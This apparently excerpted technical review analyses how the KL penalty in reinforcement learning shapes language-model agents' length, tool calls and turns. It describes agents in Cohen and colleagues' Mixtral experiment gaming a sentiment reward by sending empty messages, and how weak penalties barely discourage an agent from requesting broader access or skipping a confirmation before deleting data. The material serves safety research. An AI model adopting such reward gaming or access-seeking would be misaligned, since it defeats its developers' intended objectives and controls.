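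PPO can also affect length through λ, a parameter that determines how far a reward at the end of a response reaches back to earlier tokens. With λ at 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only about 0.6% of the final difference between the reward and the value network's prediction. If a wrong answer earns a negative reward, stopping brings nearly the full negative reward while continuing postpones it, so the policy learns to continue. For a correct answer, the effect reverses and favours stopping sooner.

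Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a model on four problems it could not solve, with a constant reward of −0.5 and λ at 0.95, and its responses grew longer. With λ at 1, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero, the final reward reaches every token in full, which removes the incentive to delay it. The value network can also bias response length. Zhang and colleagues describe research that found that initialising it from a reward model trained only on final tokens led PPO to favour shorter responses.

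Comparisons between whole recipes cannot separate these causes. DAPO, for instance, drops the KL penalty, but it also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, allows larger increases in token probabilities and penalises very long responses. A difference in response length between DAPO and ordinary GRPO could come from any of these changes.

### Explicit length penalties

Developers who want shorter responses often add a separate term for length. Zhang and colleagues describe rewards that favour a target length, rewards that favour brevity when the answer is correct, and penalties for exceeding a limit. Another design gives wrong answers more reward when they are long, to encourage further reasoning, and correct answers more reward when they are short.

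Using such a term shows that developers did not expect the rest of their recipe to produce the lengths they wanted, but it does not show that removing the KL penalty caused the problem. Light-R1, a recipe for distilled reasoning models, kept its KL term and still used the reward that favours long wrong answers and short correct ones.

An explicit penalty on every token carries a risk that the KL penalty largely avoids. Fatemi and colleagues point out that a model may learn to stop before solving the problem, because stopping early reliably reduces the per-token penalty, while continuing may not produce a correct answer. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, for example, a 5,000-token attempt loses 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points over stopping at once. The right penalty size therefore depends on the difficulty of the problem.

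## Judging the charge on extra tool calls and turns

An AI agent can take extra steps by calling tools or continuing for more turns, as well as by writing more text. As with extra tokens, the exact objective penalizes an extra call only to the extent that the reference model would be unlikely to make it. There is less experimental evidence for tool calls and turns than for length, because studies of agent training that varied or dropped the penalty did not report how many steps the agents took.

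### Text that the agent reads but does not write

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to answer questions using a search engine. The model writes its reasoning, then either a search query or a final answer. After a query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a cap on the number of actions.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues leave the words in search results out of both the reward part of the update and the KL term, because the model did not choose them, and they divide by the number of tokens the model wrote. *MaskSearch* (2025), another method for training search agents, also excludes retrieved tokens from the gradient. This agrees with the exact objective, in which a tool's output cancels from the log ratio, so a search that returns ten pages adds no more to the penalty than one that returns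 a sentence.

Code without this exclusion could create a charge or a bonus for reading, because it would compare how well the policy and the reference predict text that neither of them wrote. With k3 in the reward, no retrieved token could lower the penalty and most would raise it slightly, so longer results would tend to increase the penalty more. With k1, retrieved tokens could raise or lower the penalty. If training had made the policy worse than the reference at predicting web pages by 0.01 nats per token, 1,500 retrieved tokens would lower the measured divergence by 15 nats, and the agent could earn reward by searching.

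### Choosing an action and wording it

The divergence for one step has two parts. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, group together all the responses that move an agent to the same next state, such as running a particular test. If a is the action and every probability depends on the text so far, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{step}} \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \;+\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\text{wording} \mid a)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{wording} \mid a)\big)$$

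The first sum measures how far the policy departs from the reference in its choice of action, and the second measures how far it departs in its wording of each action. Song and Zhu show that the second sum is zero for the best policy if wording has no effect on the reward, because departing from the reference's wording would then increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

Suppose the reference makes an extra search before answering 20% of the time. A policy that always searches incurs a KL penalty of log 5, or about 1.6 nats, for that choice. If the reference searches 95% of the time, the penalty is only about 0.05 nats. The length of the query makes no difference if the reference would have worded it the same way. If the policy always uses a phrasing that the reference would choose one time in ten, the wording adds another 2.3 nats.

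Five extra searches would add 8 nats in the first case and 0.26 in the second if the reference model's probability of searching stayed the same after each search. But the reference may be more likely to search again after four searches, in which case later calls would add less than the first.

The penalty can also keep an agent making calls it doesn't need. If the reference makes a search 95% of the time, a policy that never makes it incurs 3 nats, about sixty times as much as a policy that always does.

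In a real agent, the penalty for a tool call may fall on the reasoning before it. If the reference model writes "I should check this" 20% of the time and then always searches, a policy that always writes the sentence incurs the 1.6 nats on that sentence, and the search itself appears to add nothing. Opening a project file and opening a file of passwords may use the same tool, but they should count as different actions because they have different consequences.

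Song and Zhu tested the theory's account of action choice on two small tasks. Qwen3.5-9B picked the next of eight safety tests in one task and the next of twelve checkpoints in a physics problem in the other. Each test or checkpoint had a fixed reward. Over eight rounds of training, the formula for the best policy predicted the changes in the model's choices fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. The predictions needed one fitted scale factor per task, because the model had moved only about a third of the way to the exact optimum. Every valid response had to name another test or checkpoint, so the experiment does not show how the penalty affects optional steps.

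### Evidence from training agents

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on several games and a simulated shopping site. In an experiment with PPO, removing the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.001, raised the peak success rate and delayed training collapse.

The listed metrics include success rate, entropy and response length, but not the number of turns or actions. Attempts were limited to 5 turns and 10 actions, which would have hidden part of any effect. One of the games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, also subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every action. At a β of 0.001, the KL penalty would match that only if each action added 100 nats of KL.

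Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, would have been a better test of whether the KL penalty discourages extra moves, because it gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracted nothing for each move. Even there, the comparison might have revealed little about the penalty. The paper used the k1 estimator and wrote the KL term as part of PPO's objective, which suggests that the term was in the loss. If so, the term only added noise, and removing that noise could explain the improvement.

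Response length is also a poor substitute for the number of steps an agent takes, because the agent could write less before each move and still make as many moves. In Sokoban, average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 training steps.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the KL penalty more systematically and measured success, entropy and how well the prompt could be identified from the reasoning. They found that the penalty mainly kept the policy near the reference, without making the agent's reasoning depend more on its task. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments they examined, but they did not break this result down by KL strength.

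In the study, the reward's part of the gradient was larger for prompts where the reward varied more between attempts, while the combined part from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus stayed the same. This suggests that the penalty matters most on tasks that an agent always solves or always fails, where these two terms would make up most of the update. On those tasks, the KL penalty would probably pull the number of tool calls towards the reference model's usual number, whether that is higher or lower, but the study did not test this.

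*Search-R1* lets the agent make extra calls, since its prompt allows any number of searches and its reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one. However, its baselines are other ways of answering the questions, such as retrieving documents once at the start or training without a search engine, so they do not show what the KL term does.

None of these three studies isolates the penalty's effect on the number of tool calls or turns. Measuring that effect would not be hard, since *ProCredit* counted turns when it tested discounting.

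One could test this directly by giving an agent a tool whose results never help, putting a summed k1 penalty in the reward, and using two references, one that calls the tool 20% of the time and one that calls it 95% of the time. Under the exact objective, the best policy would call the tool as often as its reference does at any β. Adding a fixed charge of 0.02 per call would lower the rates to about 13% and 92% at a β of 0.04.

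### When a small divergence permits unwanted behaviour

A policy can have a small KL divergence from its reference and still behave in ways that the people the reference imitates never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* for an idealised reference that learns from the behaviour of trusted humans. The reference predicts what the humans will do using every computer program that fits their observed behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs.

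Their theorem concerns what happens after an event E that has never occurred before. For any target v below the highest achievable value, there is a policy that exceeds the target and whose divergence from the reference has a limit. In bits, the limit that their proof establishes is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;\leq\; K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

Here ξ is the reference, h is the history so far, U is the function the agent maximises, and d is a constant. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises something, so it is small for anything simple.

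For each program that the reference gives weight to, the proof constructs a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then seeks high reward. The second program's code is longer only by the number of bits on the right-hand side, so its weight is smaller by a limited factor. Because E has never happened, the training data fit both programs equally well. The reference must therefore assign at least a certain probability to reward-seeking behaviour after E, and the negative logarithm of that probability limits the divergence.

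The limit does not grow with the number of steps that follow. If the right-hand side were 30 bits, or 21 nats, the penalty at a β of 0.001 would be at most about 0.02, whether the agent then acted for a hundred steps or a million. The agent could also imitate the reference, adding nothing to the divergence, until a suitable event occurred. More training data would do little to prevent this, because it takes an extremely long time to run out of simple events that have never happened before.

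The direction of the KL matters too. Training a model to imitate people makes KL(people || model) small, but this does not limit KL(policy || people). Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. If the policy is identical to the model, KL(policy || model) is zero and KL(policy || people) is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model that had only been pretrained. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and another copy of Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, over which the researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats.

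The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to draw empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty exchanges, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added little divergence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons.

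The 20-nat agents also learned to put one line break between messages instead of two, which left room for more exchanges and therefore more rewards. This again added a roughly one-time charge. So the KL limit did not stop the agents from learning to take more turns when extra turns earned more reward.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total divergence budget. This halved the divergence available per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because longer episodes left more time after the agents switched to sending empty messages. The researchers conclude that developers should consider the total divergence rather than the average per token.

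### How far the result applies

A defender of the KL penalty can accept the theorem and still doubt that harmful plans have a small divergence in practice. No one can run the idealised reference, and the theorem gives no figure for a real model. Silence is unusually easy for a language model to continue, whereas a plan to find and use credentials would require many specific actions, and the reference might assign each one a low probability even after the previous ones. Ten actions with a probability of 1% each would add up to 46 nats of divergence. The usual reference has also had instruction training, unlike the Mixtral model in the experiment, and that training may make such actions even less likely.

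Cohen and colleagues concede that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly, and that the experiment does not show that the policies with the highest rewards are simple. They also defend KL against total variation distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If developers limited total variation distance instead, only the actions that maximise the reward would gain probability, even with a perfectly trustworthy reference. A finite KL, by contrast, rules out anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

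One could also object that the experiment used a fixed budget, which an agent can use without losing reward, whereas an ordinary penalty reduces the reward with every nat. The researchers tried an ordinary penalty first. With a small coefficient, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and with a large one it never learned. These results could reflect tuning difficulties, so they are weak evidence about penalties in general.

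The reply therefore refutes any claim that dangerous plans generally have a small divergence from real references. The silent teachers are still a counterexample to the assumption that a small total divergence keeps an agent's behaviour ordinary. How much a plan adds to the penalty depends on how likely the reference is to continue it after the first few steps, and developers would have to measure that.

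Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted humans. It asks for help when those models disagree. A policy that stays close to this reference would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the humans. Nobody has a practical way to build such a reference yet.

### Preparatory and acquisitive steps

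None of these experiments measured steps that gather information, access or resources, so the following conclusions about such steps are inferred from the formulas. The KL penalty does not depend on what a step is for or how much harm it could do.

Suppose an agent could request broader file access before starting a task. If the reference makes the request with probability q, a policy that always makes it gains only on the tasks where the reference would not have. Compared with copying the reference, always making the request improves the objective if it raises the chance of success by more than

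$$\Delta p \;=\; \beta\,\frac{-\log q}{1-q}$$

This assumes a reward of 1 for success, a penalty summed in the reward, and no other departures from the reference.

| How often the reference makes the request | Charge for always making it (nats) | Gain in success needed at β = 0.04 | Gain in success needed at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 19 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
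| 20% | 1.6 | 8 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| 95% | 0.05 | 4 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

At a β of 0.04, the penalty would prevent a policy from always making a rare request that helped only slightly. At 0.001, it would hardly discourage even a request that the reference makes 1% of the time. In the last row, the required gain matters little because a policy that copied the reference would make the request on 95% of tasks.

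A reference model already trained on transcripts of successful agents may be closer to the last row than the first. Such transcripts may often begin with listing files, checking permissions or looking for available tools, and a model that imitates them would give these steps high probability. The penalty would then preserve the steps, even on tasks that don't need them. Refreshing the reference could have the same effect. If a round of training increased how often the policy made a request from 1% to 90% of tasks, and the trained policy became the new reference, the charge for always making that request would fall from 4.6 nats to 0.1.

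The penalty can also protect cautious behaviour. If the reference asks the user for confirmation 95% of the time before deleting data, a policy that never asks incurs a KL divergence of 3 nats. But at a β of 0.001, that reduces the reward by only 0.003, so even a small reward gain from skipping the question would outweigh it.

Training makes a step more common only if the step helps earn reward, or if noise or a flaw in the code happens to reinforce it. A low charge therefore does not by itself make an agent acquire more access or resources.

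Developers can estimate the charge for a step before training by running the reference model many times from the same point in a task and counting how often it takes that step. They would need to repeat the count from later points in the trained agent's transcripts, since a step that is rare at the start of a task may be common once the agent has taken several similar ones.
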